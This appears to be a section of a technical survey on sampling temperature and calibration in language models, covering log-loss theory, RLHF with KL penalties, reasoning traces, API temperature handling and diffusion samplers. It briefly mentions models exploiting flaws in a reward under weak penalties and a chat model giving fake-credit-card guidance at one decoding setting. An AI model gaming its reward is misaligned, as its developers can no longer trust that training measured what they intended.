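Real models don't learn the true distribution of text, so the argument needs a weaker condition that they might meet. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) propose the condition that no simple adjustment of the model's predictions reduces the loss by much. They prove that a model meeting this condition is approximately calibrated, and that a nearly calibrated model approximately meets it.

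Changing the temperature is one such adjustment. With $\beta = 1/T$, Mattei and Loureiro show that the slope of the average loss is

$$\frac{dL}{d\beta} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,(\text{actual loss} - \text{expected loss})$$

The expected loss is the average loss the model would have if outcomes followed its own tempered probabilities. Since the loss is convex in $\beta$, $T = 1$ is the best temperature exactly when the actual and expected losses are equal there. If the actual loss is higher, the model is overconfident overall and a higher temperature would reduce the loss. Mattei and Loureiro trace this check to the statistician D. R. Cox, who in 1958 checked the calibration of yes-or-no forecasts by testing whether $\beta$ differed from 1.

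A model can pass this check without being calibrated. Suppose half of its yes-or-no answers have a confidence of 0.7 and are right 60% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.9 and are right 94% of the time. The overconfidence and underconfidence almost cancel, so no other temperature would noticeably reduce the loss. If the model were calibrated, more flexible adjustments, such as changing each group's confidence separately, wouldn't reduce the loss either.

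### From tokens to meanings

Nakkiran and colleagues extend this reasoning to meanings. In their example, a model is 70% confident in its leading answer on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. An obvious fix is to lower the probability of every string in the leading cluster whenever the confidence is 70%. Multiplying these strings' probabilities by 0.64 and rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1 lowers the cluster's probability to 60%.

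Over 100 such questions, the repair raises the loss by $\ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.154$ on each of the 60 that the model had right. On each of the 40 it had wrong, the loss falls by $\ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.288$, because the other answers now share 0.4 instead of 0.3. The total loss falls by about 2.3. The wording of the correct answer doesn't matter, because the repair multiplies the probability of every string in the leading cluster by one factor and that of every string outside it by another.

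Their theorem generalises the example. A model's confidence in its leading cluster is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers its log-loss, where the size of the adjustment may depend only on the confidence. The proof writes the factor as $e^\tau$, so that $\tau = 0$ means no adjustment. The slope of the average loss at $\tau = 0$ is the confidence minus the accuracy, or 0.10 in the example. A small adjustment lowers the loss unless this slope is zero, in which case no adjustment does, because the loss is convex in $\tau$.

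The theorem holds for every model and every way of grouping strings. It also holds for the distribution that a sampler produces at $T = 0.5$, which is calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would lower that distribution's own loss. The proof alone therefore doesn't make $T = 1$ special. It becomes special if we also assume that pretraining has already made the adjustments that would lower the raw distribution's loss.

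### What remains conjecture

Nakkiran and colleagues state that assumption informally. They suppose that no easily learned adjustment would lower the loss of a model that has only been pretrained. An earlier theorem partly supports this. It shows that if small neural networks can represent a set of adjustments, minimising the loss over slightly larger networks produces a model whose loss those adjustments can barely lower.

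A language model faces an extra difficulty, because it has to adjust the probability of a meaning one token at a time. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the adjusted probability of each next token is proportional to

$$p(\text{token}) \times \left[1 + (e^\tau - 1)\,g\right]$$

where $g$ is the probability that the answer will end up in the leading cluster if the model chooses that token.

For example, the earlier model that begins with an interjection names Paris with a total probability of 0.52, always after "Aha" but only 20% of the time after "Hmm". If its confidence should be 0.40, the factor $e^\tau$ must be 0.615. The formula multiplies the probability of "Aha" by 0.615 and that of "Hmm" by 0.923, so after rescaling, "Hmm" rises from 0.60 to 0.69. It then lowers the probability of Paris after "Hmm" from 0.20 to 0.13, which brings the total for Paris to 0.40. Before naming any city,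 the network must therefore account for how likely each interjection is to lead to Paris.

If a model can already compute $g$ at every step, a small circuit added to it could carry out the adjustment. This is also a theorem, but it shows only that such a circuit exists. It is a conjecture that training would find it.

These steps lead to the prediction that a pretrained-only model should be calibrated over meanings when it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed, even if it doesn't know which answer is right.

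*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) contains a simpler version of the argument. It multiplies the probabilities of all strings above a threshold by one common factor and rescales. The slope of the loss then equals the gap between the total probability the model gives those strings and their true total, so a gap means training has not reached a local minimum. This version assumes much less about training, because a single number describes the whole adjustment, but its conclusion is also much weaker, because overconfidence on some questions can still offset underconfidence on others.

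### The test on pretrained-only models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested their prediction in over 650 evaluations of pretrained-only and post-trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four sets of questions: school mathematics from GSM8K, mostly competition-level mathematics from OpenMathInstruct-2, trivia from TriviaQA, and factual questions from SimpleQA, which were chosen because they were hard for OpenAI's models. Each prompt began with five example questions and answers. The model then answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, on the mathematics questions, after writing out its reasoning.

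They estimated each model's confidence from 50 answers per question at $T = 1$ and measured miscalibration with a smoothed version of the expected calibration error.

When the 28 pretrained-only models (from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families) answered directly, nearly all the results were well calibrated. Models with a billion parameters or fewer were also well calibrated, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. A weak model can therefore be calibrated if it spreads its answers widely on the questions it usually gets wrong. Post-trained models and models that wrote out their reasoning were often miscalibrated, as the theory allows.

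The results for full sentences matter most for cluster probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues varied the sentence structure of their examples to encourage different phrasings, and the models stayed calibrated. At $T = 1$, splitting a meaning's probability among many phrasings doesn't change the total.

They also tested the proposed mechanism on GSM8K. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, to teach five Qwen2.5 models to give a short answer immediately. For each of the three styles, the trained model had to match how often the original model gave each answer. The harder this was to learn, the worse the original model's calibration tended to be. But there were only 15 combinations of model and style, and the relationship depends largely on the contrast between six hard cases and the rest. Five of those six involve written reasoning, which could affect calibration in other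 ways.

The theory also explains why these models differ from image classifiers, which are sometimes badly overconfident even though they are also trained to minimize log-loss. According to Nakkiran and colleagues, developers of language models watch the loss on unseen text and stop training before it rises, while developers of classifiers care about accuracy and often train past that point.

Even with 50 answers per question, the small-sample bias described earlier makes the models look slightly too confident. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) prove that this bias shrinks with more samples. If a model gives each of twenty answers a probability of 0.05, the most common answer in 50 samples has an average share of about 0.11. Wang and colleagues suggest choosing the answer with one batch of samples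 and measuring its share in another. This gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen answer's probability, though by chance that answer may not be the model's most probable one.

### How would other temperatures have done?

Nakkiran and colleagues sampled only at $T = 1$, so their results support this setting but don't compare it with other temperatures. No one seems to have published a test of how well pretrained-only models are calibrated over meanings at several temperatures.

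For simple questions, arithmetic can stand in for part of the missing comparison. Suppose a model gives one-token yes-or-no answers, and that 100 of them have a probability of 0.80 at $T = 1$ and are right 80 times. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises their probability to 0.94. Temperature doesn't change which answer leads, so the leading answers are still right 80 times, and the model is now overconfident by 14 percentage points. The same calculation for other confidences and temperatures gives:

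| Confidence at $T = 1$ | Share right at any temperature | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 0.9$ | $T = 1.1$ | $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Any temperature other than 1 shifts every confidence strictly between 0.5 and 1. A model that is calibrated on such questions at $T = 1$ is therefore miscalibrated at every other temperature, unless its confidence is always 0.5 or 1.

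At a temperature of 0.9 or 1.1, however, the shifts are at most about 0.02, which would be hard to distinguish from sampling error and imperfect clustering. The good results at $T = 1$ are strong evidence against temperatures of 0.5 and 2 on questions like these, but almost no evidence against 0.9.

The calculation is less conclusive for longer answers. As shown earlier, lowering the temperature can reduce the probability of the leading meaning or make a different meaning lead, so confidence and accuracy can both change. The model might then happen to be calibrated at a second temperature.

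The measured comparisons come from other kinds of model, such as the post-trained forecaster of Sarfati and colleagues and the activation oracles of Torrielli and colleagues. Torrielli and colleagues recommend $T = 1$ for their oracles when no labelled cases are available. The largest calibration error at $T = 1$ across the four oracles was smaller than the largest error of any other method they tried for free text. The best temperature varied between oracles, so $T = 1$ was a safe default but not always the best setting.

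### A comparison by log-loss

In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) come closest to comparing $T = 1$ with other temperatures in pretrained-only models. They gave Llama and Qwen models the opening of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a solution to a programming problem, and measured the log-loss on the text that people had written next. Lowering the temperature to 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 or 0.8 raised the loss. This supports $T = 1$ over lower temperatures, but they report no results for temperatures above 1.

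Cut-offs do even worse by this measure because they give the tokens they remove a probability of zero. If a person uses one of those tokens, the log-loss is infinite.

Other results in the same paper complicate the case for $T = 1$. If a model's uncertainty is accurate, the entropy of its generated text should equal its log-loss on human text. At $T = 1$, the two were close for the first tokens, but the entropy rose as the generated text grew longer. Cao and colleagues attribute this to accumulating errors. During training, the model predicts each token from text written by people, but during sampling it continues its own text, where one odd token can lead to a context unlike anything in training. Larger models were only slightly better. At a rate typical of the paper's results on prose, reducing the gap between entropy and log-loss tenfold would require about ten billion times as much data.

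Mattei and Loureiro's formula can also be applied to whole strings. The entropy of the model's text is its expected loss, which is higher than its actual loss. The formula therefore implies that, for long texts, lowering the string-level temperature slightly below 1 would reduce the log-loss, even though lowering the token-level temperature raises it.

The gap starts small and grows with length, so it should hardly affect an answer of a few words but could matter for one of several paragraphs. Cao and colleagues did not group the text they measured by meaning, so their results don't show how much the extra entropy changes the probabilities of answers and how much it only changes the wording.

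### An argument from regrouping

Another argument for $T = 1$ doesn't depend on training. At $T = 1$, tempering tokens, strings or meanings leaves the probabilities unchanged, so all three give the same result. At other temperatures the results generally differ, as in the Paris example. Someone who thinks that $T = 0.7$ reveals a model's credences therefore also needs a reason to apply it to one of the three rather than the others.

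*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a condition to the result of Karan and Du, with a short proof that token-level and string-level tempering match only if the product of the token-level divisors is the same for every string. This happens, for example, when each token's distribution doesn't depend on the tokens before it. String-level and meaning-level tempering match only if every meaning has the same effective number of phrasings.

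The problem also arises for rules other than temperature. Suppose a rule converts the model's probability for an answer into a credence using a function $f$ that ignores how the remaining probability is divided. If two rival answers have probabilities $a$ and $b$, the credence that one or the other is right should be the sum of their credences, so $f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b)$. With $f(1) = 1$, the only function from probabilities to probabilities that always satisfies this is $f(x) = x$, which leaves every probability unchanged.

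Tempering avoids this result only because an answer's new probability also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the other answers. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. At $T = 0.5$, the first answer's probability rises to 0.67. If we merge the other two into a single answer, "something else", before tempering, the first answer's probability stays at 0.50.

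The same problem arises when statisticians combine the opinions of several experts. They can take a weighted average of the experts' probabilities, called a linear pool, or they can multiply the probabilities, each raised to a power that serves as its weight, and rescale, which is called a logarithmic pool. Raising a model's temperature to 2 is equivalent to a logarithmic pool, with equal weights, of the model and an imaginary expert who considers every option equally likely. The imaginary expert's opinion depends on whether the options are tokens, strings or meanings, so the result does too.

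*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that a logarithmic pool can give a different result when one adds up the probabilities of exclusive events before pooling instead of after. A linear pool gives the same result either way. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) cites a stronger theorem from the 1980s. Among methods that always turn coherent opinions into a coherent result, linear pooling is the only one that preserves unanimous opinions and makes the pooled probability of each event depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event. With a single expert, a linear pool returns that expert's probabilities.

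A compensating advantage of logarithmic pools is that they give the same result whether we update every expert on new evidence before pooling or update the pool afterwards. Tempering a single model loses this advantage because the imaginary expert never updates. Suppose the odds are 4 to 1 and new evidence favours the leading answer by 3 to 1. At $T = 0.5$, tempering first gives odds of 48 to 1, while updating first gives 144 to 1. At $T = 1$, both orders give 12 to 1.

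*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) questions whether a good rule must survive regrouping. In its example, a man asks two professors whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California, and how likely it is that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one professor takes the extraterrestrial idea seriously, the man should stop trusting that professor about the residence too. Had he asked only about the residence, he would have weighted their answers equally. The more detailed answers contain information about each professor's reliability, which a rule that always survives regrouping has to ignore.

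The wording of a model's answers could be informative in the same way. If wrong answers tended to vary more in wording, a correction based on wording might improve the probabilities. But temperature penalises or favours variety by a fixed formula, whether or not variety is related to error. The objection could justify a correction that has been tested against right answers, but it doesn't justify choosing another temperature by default.

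A more serious limit of the regrouping argument is that it gives no reason to start from the raw distribution; only the facts about training do. A sampler at $T = 0.5$ also gives every string a definite probability, and these probabilities add up over meanings just as consistently as the raw ones. If we started from that distribution and left it unchanged, it would pass every test in the argument. The argument therefore shows only that tempering a distribution further causes problems, whichever one we start from.

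### What calibration cannot settle

Calibration is measured over a whole set of questions, so models with very different confidences on individual questions can both be calibrated. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. It is calibrated if its confidence is 0.6 on every question, but also if its confidence is 0.9 on 50 questions, of which it gets 45 right, and 0.3 on the other 50, of which it gets 15 right. These confidences differ by 0.3 on every question. Good calibration at $T = 1$ therefore doesn't show that a confidence of 0.6 on a particular question is the model's credence about it.

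Log-loss distinguishes between these two cases and favours the more informative confidences. But it still ranks forecasts by accuracy, and a more accurate forecast is a better guide for the user, but not necessarily a better report of a belief.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested only the leading answer. A model's probability for that answer could match how often it is correct even if the remaining probability is divided wrongly among the others. Nakkiran and colleagues consider calibration over all answers too much to expect, because there are too many possible adjustments for a model to learn them all. The evidence for $T = 1$ therefore provides little information about a meaning that appears in 5% of answers, or about semantic entropy, which depends on every cluster.

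Proper scoring rules were designed for people who already have a credence and must decide what to report. Under log-loss, they do best by reporting it honestly. Pretraining has no separate step of deciding what to report. It changes the network until the raw distribution scores well, and the log-loss argument for $T = 1$ doesn't require a credence that exists before the output. That argument establishes that the raw probabilities are trained forecasts, but a defender of $T = 1$ must also argue that such forecasts should count as credences.

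The probabilities a model learns in training are also forecasts of text. If 70% of the texts that answer a question repeat a popular misconception, a model with the lowest possible log-loss gives the misconception a probability of 0.7. That is an accurate forecast of the text, but it is far too high as a degree of belief that the misconception is true. Wang and colleagues similarly note that answers can agree completely, giving one meaning a probability of 1, and still be wrong.

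In the experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, the two kinds of forecast were probably close, because after five quiz questions with correct answers, the text most likely to follow a sixth question is another correct answer. Their theory strictly applies only to questions drawn from the same distribution as the training text, but they argue that pretraining data is varied enough for models to behave as if ordinary question sets met this condition. They would expect calibration to fail on TruthfulQA, for example, which collects common misconceptions.

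## Does the case for temperature 1 hold for chat models, reasoning models and commercial services?

The log-loss argument applies to models that have only been pretrained, but most people use post-trained ones. Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict example answers written by experts. This stage also minimises log-loss, so training still fits the distribution at $T = 1$, but now to a small, curated set of demonstrations. The argument fails at the next stage, when developers train the model to maximise a reward.

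### What reward training does to the distribution

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. For mathematics and programming, the reward can instead come from an automatic check of the answer.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show what happens if reward is the only goal. The average reward is highest when all the probability goes to the string with the highest reward, or to the few strings that tie for first place. This is true even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. To prevent this collapse, developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and maximise

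$$J(\pi) = \sum_s \pi(s)\,r(s) - \beta \sum_s \pi(s) \ln\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi_0(s)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model's distribution over strings, $\pi$ is the new one and $r(s)$ is the reward for string $s$. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the $1/T$ for which Mattei and Loureiro use the same letter.)

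To find the best $\pi$, define

$$\pi^*(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(s)\,e^{r(s)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_s \pi_0(s)\,e^{r(s)/\beta}$$

Solving for the reward gives $r(s) = \beta \ln Z + \beta \ln[\pi^*(s)/\pi_0(s)]$. Substituting this into $J$ cancels the $\pi_0$ terms and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best distribution is therefore the original distribution times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled to sum to 1.

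Suppose a pretrained-only model faces many questions on which it gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.4. A is right on 60% of them, so the model is calibrated, but it can't tell which questions are the exceptions. Developers now train it with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On average A earns 0.6 and B earns 0.4, so the formula multiplies A's odds of 1.5 to 1 by $e^{0.2/\beta}$:

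| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Probability of A at $T = 1$ |
|---|---|
| very large | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 |
| approaching 0 | 1 |

A is still right 60% of the time in every row. All six probabilities come from distributions at $T = 1$ with nothing cut off, yet only the first is calibrated. Rewarding right answers makes the model overconfident because the average reward rises as the model gives the likelier answer more often, and the reward has no penalty for overconfidence.

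Real training only approximates $\pi^*$, so the table shows the direction of the effect better than its size. Developers also don't choose $\beta$ to make probabilities accurate. According to *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), they usually find a value by trial and error. If $\beta$ is too large, the model hardly changes, and if it is too small, the model exploits flaws in the reward and loses abilities such as writing coherently.

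### How far the penalty acts like a temperature

Korbak and colleagues call $\beta$ a temperature because it divides the reward just as $T$ divides a token's score. The two have different effects, however. For a choice between two one-token answers, the log-odds after reward training and sampling at temperature $T$ are

$$\frac{1}{T}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} + \frac{r(A) - r(B)}{\beta}\right]$$

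A higher sampling temperature $T$ can compensate for a small penalty strength $\beta$, but usually not exactly, because $\beta$ scales only the reward, whereas $T$ scales both the reward and the original log-odds.

With $\beta = 0.1$ in the example, a temperature of 5.9 brings A's probability back from 0.92 to 0.60. If the model had been correctly 80% sure before reward training, restoring that probability would take a temperature of 5.3, and if it had been correctly 99% sure, 3.1. A single temperature of 5.6 would give 0.61 instead of 0.60, 0.79 instead of 0.80, and 0.93 instead of 0.99. In this idealised case, one temperature can correct most of the overconfidence, though it leaves the model underconfident on the easiest questions.

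Changing the temperature can fail completely as a repair when the reward measures something other than truth. If two answers are each one token long, and raters like a popular misconception so much that training makes it more probable than the right answer, no temperature can restore their original order.

Liu and colleagues found a way to change $\beta$ itself after training. The trained distribution $\pi_\beta$ divided by the original one is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, so raising this ratio to a power $\lambda$ gives $e^{\lambda r/\beta}$, the factor for a penalty of $\beta/\lambda$. The distribution for that penalty is therefore

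$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(s) \propto \pi_0(s)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi_\beta(s)^{\lambda}$$

This is the original model at $\lambda = 0$ and the trained one at $\lambda = 1$, and above 1 it behaves like a model trained with a weaker penalty. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the model trained at $\beta = 0.1$ gives A a probability of 0.80, the same as a model trained at $\beta = 0.2$.

In practice, the method runs both the original and the trained model and mixes their scores at each token, with weight $\lambda$ on the trained model and $1 - \lambda$ on the original. This is an approximation, for the same reason that token-level tempering differs from string-level tempering, but Liu and colleagues report that it closely matches the behaviour of models retrained with the corresponding penalty. Ordinary temperature is the special case in which the original model gives every token the same probability, with $\lambda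 = 1/T$.

Changing $\lambda$ can also change the meaning of an answer. Liu and colleagues asked Zephyr-7B, a small chat model, how to make a fake credit card. At $\lambda = 0$ the model gave instructions. At 1/6 its answer expressed disapproval of crime but still gave a general overview, and at 1 it strongly advised against making one. At 10 the text started to lose coherence. If we grouped many such answers into refusals and instructions, the share of each would depend on $\lambda$ even with $T$ fixed at 1.

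Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula for $\pi^*$ as Bayes' rule, with the original distribution as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence and the trained distribution as the posterior. This interpretation might still justify $T = 1$. If the reward were the log-likelihood of real evidence about which answer is true, and $\beta$ were 1, the trained distribution would be a credence updated on that evidence. But setting $\beta$ to 0.5 would count the same evidence twice. Also, human ratings are mainly evidence about what people like, and raters often disagree. In two studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, pairs of annotators preferred the same text only 68% and 72% of the time.

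### Calibration at temperature 1 after post-training

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the effect of each training stage by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B: the pretrained model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, but it aims for the same optimum, $\pi^*$. At $T = 1$, the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

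The log-loss argument implies this result, since every training stage except the last used log-loss. The evidence comes from a single lineage of small models, but it fits the wider comparison described earlier, in which the miscalibrated post-trained models were typically overconfident.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested a chat model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its probabilities appeared very poorly calibrated at $T = 1$, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. They also noted that in earlier tests of gender bias, RLHF models had scored much like a pretrained-only model at a lower temperature.

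Reward training acts exactly like a lower temperature when the reward rises in proportion to the log-probability the original model gave a string. If $r(s) = k \ln \pi_0(s)$ for some constant $k$, then $\pi^*$ is proportional to $\pi_0^{1 + k/\beta}$, which is string-level tempering. With $k/\beta = 1.5$, the exponent is 2.5, and sampling one-token answers at temperature 2.5 would restore the original distribution. The 2022 result suggests that training had done something close to this on those three evaluations.

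The repair is less useful for meaning clusters. In the same paper's calibration experiments, the model chose among labelled options such as "(A)" and "(B)", so each answer was one token. Kadavath and colleagues considered it crucial to show the model the options first, because they did not expect good calibration without them when an answer could be phrased in many ways. A temperature of 2.5 is harmless when we only read the probabilities of a few letters, but in free text it would favour answers with many phrasings and produce a lot of nonsense.

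Kadavath and colleagues also warned that more intensive reward training might cause damage that no change in temperature could repair. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that the confidence GPT-4 stated in words was substantially better calibrated than its probabilities, even after they fitted a temperature to those probabilities. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, write that token-level calibration is often significantly worse after RLHF.

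A more recent paper, *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), suggests that temperature is a weak substitute for further training. It measures how far a model's outputs are from a target distribution, with 0 as a perfect match. For Qwen3-8B, raising the temperature from 1 to 3 reduced the distance from 0.322 to 0.252, while two kinds of fine-tuning reduced it to 0.140 and 0.120 with the temperature still at 1. For the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, raising the temperature to 2 increased the distance from 0.313 to 0.416.

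### When the model writes out its reasoning

Reasoning causes a different problem for $T = 1$, and it affects pretrained-only models too. As described earlier, the probability of a reasoning model's answer $a$ is a sum over reasoning traces $z$. At temperature $T$, it is

$$P_T(a \mid x) = \sum_z P_T(z \mid x)\,P_T(a \mid x, z)$$

Temperature changes both factors. The second is often close to 0 or 1, because the trace usually determines the answer. In those cases, temperature affects the answer mostly by changing which trace the model samples.

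The probability of an answer can be far more sensitive to temperature when the model reasons first, because small changes at each step compound. Suppose a calculation has ten steps, and at $T = 1$ the model has a 95% chance of continuing correctly at each step and a 5% chance of a slip. Any slip leads to a wrong answer, and different slips lead to different wrong answers. The right answer then has a probability of $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$ at $T = 1$, 0.97 at $T = 0.5$ and 0.13 at $T = 2$. A one-token answer with the same probability of 0.60 at $T = 1$ would have 0.69 at $T = 0.5$ and 0.55 at $T = 2$.

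The example also shows how a model can be underconfident at $T = 1$. If the same ten-step pattern held for every question, the model's most common answer would always be right, but its confidence would be only 0.60. Nakkiran and colleagues found this underconfidence when pretrained-only models wrote out their reasoning on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The most common answer was almost always correct but made up only a weak plurality of the samples.

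Lowering the temperature would help in the ten-step example, but it wouldn't help in every case. Post-trained models that wrote out their reasoning were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder problems of OpenMathInstruct. A temperature change that raised their confidence on both sets would improve calibration on GSM8K and worsen it on OpenMathInstruct.

The log-loss argument fails here because it applies only when a model can predict its own answers from the question alone, as Nakkiran and colleagues explain. On a hard problem, a model usually can't do this until it has worked through the steps. Written reasoning is useful for the same reason, since the extra computation leads to answers the model could not have produced at once.

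At $T = 1$, the same network gives two sets of probabilities for a question, depending on whether the prompt asks for reasoning. The pretrained-only models were calibrated on the same mathematics questions when they answered immediately but badly calibrated after reasoning, even though reasoning can make the answers more accurate. A defender of $T = 1$ might reply that the probabilities after reasoning are still the model's credences, only badly calibrated ones, but setting $T$ to 1 doesn't determine which set contains the credences.

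### What commercial services let users choose

Researchers can set $T = 1$ on a model they run themselves, but some commercial services no longer let users choose the temperature.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells users to leave temperature, top-p and top-k out of their requests, and some values cause an error. In 2025, Anthropic still let users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 set either temperature or top-p, but not both. Models released after Claude Opus 4.6 don't support top-p or top-k, according to Anthropic's developer documentation.

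Claude Fable 5.2 always reasons, but users can control how much with a setting called "effort", which has five levels. The default is high for Claude Fable 5.2 but medium for Claude Opus 5.5, so a researcher who compares the two models' answers at default settings is also comparing two depths of reasoning. Effort can change the probability of an answer, just as a decoding setting can, because that probability is a sum over reasoning traces.

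Google's cloud service still offers more control. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* says that changing the temperature can change the response even when the random seed stays the same. In an earlier version from 2025, Google Cloud also let users set top-p but noted that the available parameters can differ between models.

Intermediaries can hide these differences. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to models from many companies, uses a temperature of 1.0 if a request doesn't specify one (OpenRouter, *Parameters*). But for Claude 5 Sonnet, it ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k in the request (OpenRouter, *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*). Someone who requested ten different temperatures would get ten sets of samples and no error message, and might conclude that the model's answers barely depend on temperature.

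A service can also rescale the requested value. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published such a mapping in its model card for DeepSeek-V3-0324, a model from March 2025:

$$T_{\text{model}} = \begin{cases} 0.3 \times T_{\text{API}} & \text{if } 0 \le T_{\text{API}} \le 1 \\ T_{\text{API}} - 0.7 & \text{if } 1 < T_{\text{API}} \le 2 \end{cases}$$

Here $T_{\text{API}}$ is the temperature a developer requests through DeepSeek's programming interface, and $T_{\text{model}}$ is the temperature the sampler uses. DeepSeek says it converts the first to the second because many developers leave the temperature at the default of 1.0, while the company considers 0.3 the most suitable value for this model and uses it on its own website and app.

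For a choice between two tokens, the mapping has a large effect. If one of them has a raw probability of 0.80, its probability depends on the requested temperature as follows:

| Requested temperature | Temperature used | Probability without rescaling | Probability with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.9999 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
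| 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

A developer using DeepSeek's interface had to request a temperature of 1.7 to sample from the raw distribution. Requesting 1.0 gave a much sharper distribution than running the downloaded model at 1.0, which samples from the raw distribution. Two papers could both report using this model at a temperature of 1 and obtain very different cluster probabilities. The mapping may not apply to DeepSeek's later models.

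Users can sometimes detect rescaling that a provider hasn't disclosed. Moslonka and colleagues found that some interfaces report log-probabilities at $T = 1$ regardless of the sampling temperature. If such an interface reports a probability of 0.80 for a one-word answer, but that answer appears in 99 of 100 samples at a requested temperature of 1, the sampler isn't using the raw distribution. Users can't run this test if a service hides its log-probabilities.

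### Diffusion models have two temperatures

The case for $T = 1$ also assumes that a model has one obvious raw distribution. Models that write from left to right do, because their training loss scores each token given the ones before it, and sampling follows the same order. Diffusion language models instead begin with a row of blank positions and fill them in over several steps, in any order, often several at a time.

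These models have the usual temperature, which controls the token chosen for each position. Olausson, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Temperatures*, add a position temperature, which controls the order in which the sampler fills the positions. A common method is to fill the positions where the model is most confident first. Their version instead picks a blank position $k$ at random with a probability proportional to

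$$c_k^{1/T_{\text{pos}}}$$

where $c_k$ is the model's confidence in its proposed token at that position. As $T_{\text{pos}}$ approaches zero, the sampler always fills the most confident position first. As it grows, the order becomes completely random.

Even at a token temperature of 1, filling the most confident positions first can change the probabilities, much as a lower token temperature would. Suppose an answer has two independent positions, and each should contain a common word with probability 0.8 and a rare one with probability 0.2. The sampler proposes a word for each position, keeps the more probable word, and redraws the other. The first word it keeps is rare only if both proposals are rare, which happens 4% of the time, so it is common 96% of the time. The second is common 80% of the time, for an average of 88%. With $T_{\text{pos}} = 1$ the average is about 85%, and only a completely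 random order gives the correct 80%.

Filling several positions at once also distorts the answer probabilities, because the sampler draws those tokens independently. If a model is equally likely to answer "New York" or "Los Angeles" and fills both positions in one step, half of its answers will be "New Angeles" or "Los York".

Olausson and colleagues focus mainly on positions they call forks, where the choice of token largely determines the meaning of the whole text. In one example, a model can write a program with either of two software libraries. Its probabilities are spread between the libraries at the import line, but are too concentrated for the code that comes later. If the sampler fills in the later code first, that code determines which library is imported. In their simplified theory, raising the position temperature far enough restores the lost variety, but raising the token temperature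 doesn't, because it leaves the order in which positions are filled unchanged.

The tests used two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B-Instruct and Dream-7B-Instruct, with two sets of mathematics problems and two of programming tasks. They measured how often at least one of several samples solved a problem, which favors varied samples. Filling in the positions in order of the model's confidence, highest first, did worse than writing from left to right on all four sets. A position temperature of 1 recovered almost all of the difference, except for Dream on one of the programming sets. These results don't show which order gives calibrated probabilities.

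The log-loss argument does suggest a candidate for the raw distribution of a diffusion model. Training hides a random selection of tokens and scores the model's predictions for them, so it most closely matches a sampler that fills one position at a time in random order (an infinite position temperature) with a token temperature of 1. But in the experiments by Olausson and colleagues, random order did much worse on programming tasks than their method did at a position temperature of 1, so a developer generating code would not choose the sampler that best matches training.

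## Can the right temperature be fitted to correct answers?

After reward training, nothing ensures that a model's probabilities at $T = 1$ match how often its answers are right. We can instead ask the model questions with known answers and look for the temperature at which its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a credence of 0.7 are right 70% of the time. We want credences to be calibrated, so there is a reason beyond convenience to use this fitted temperature.

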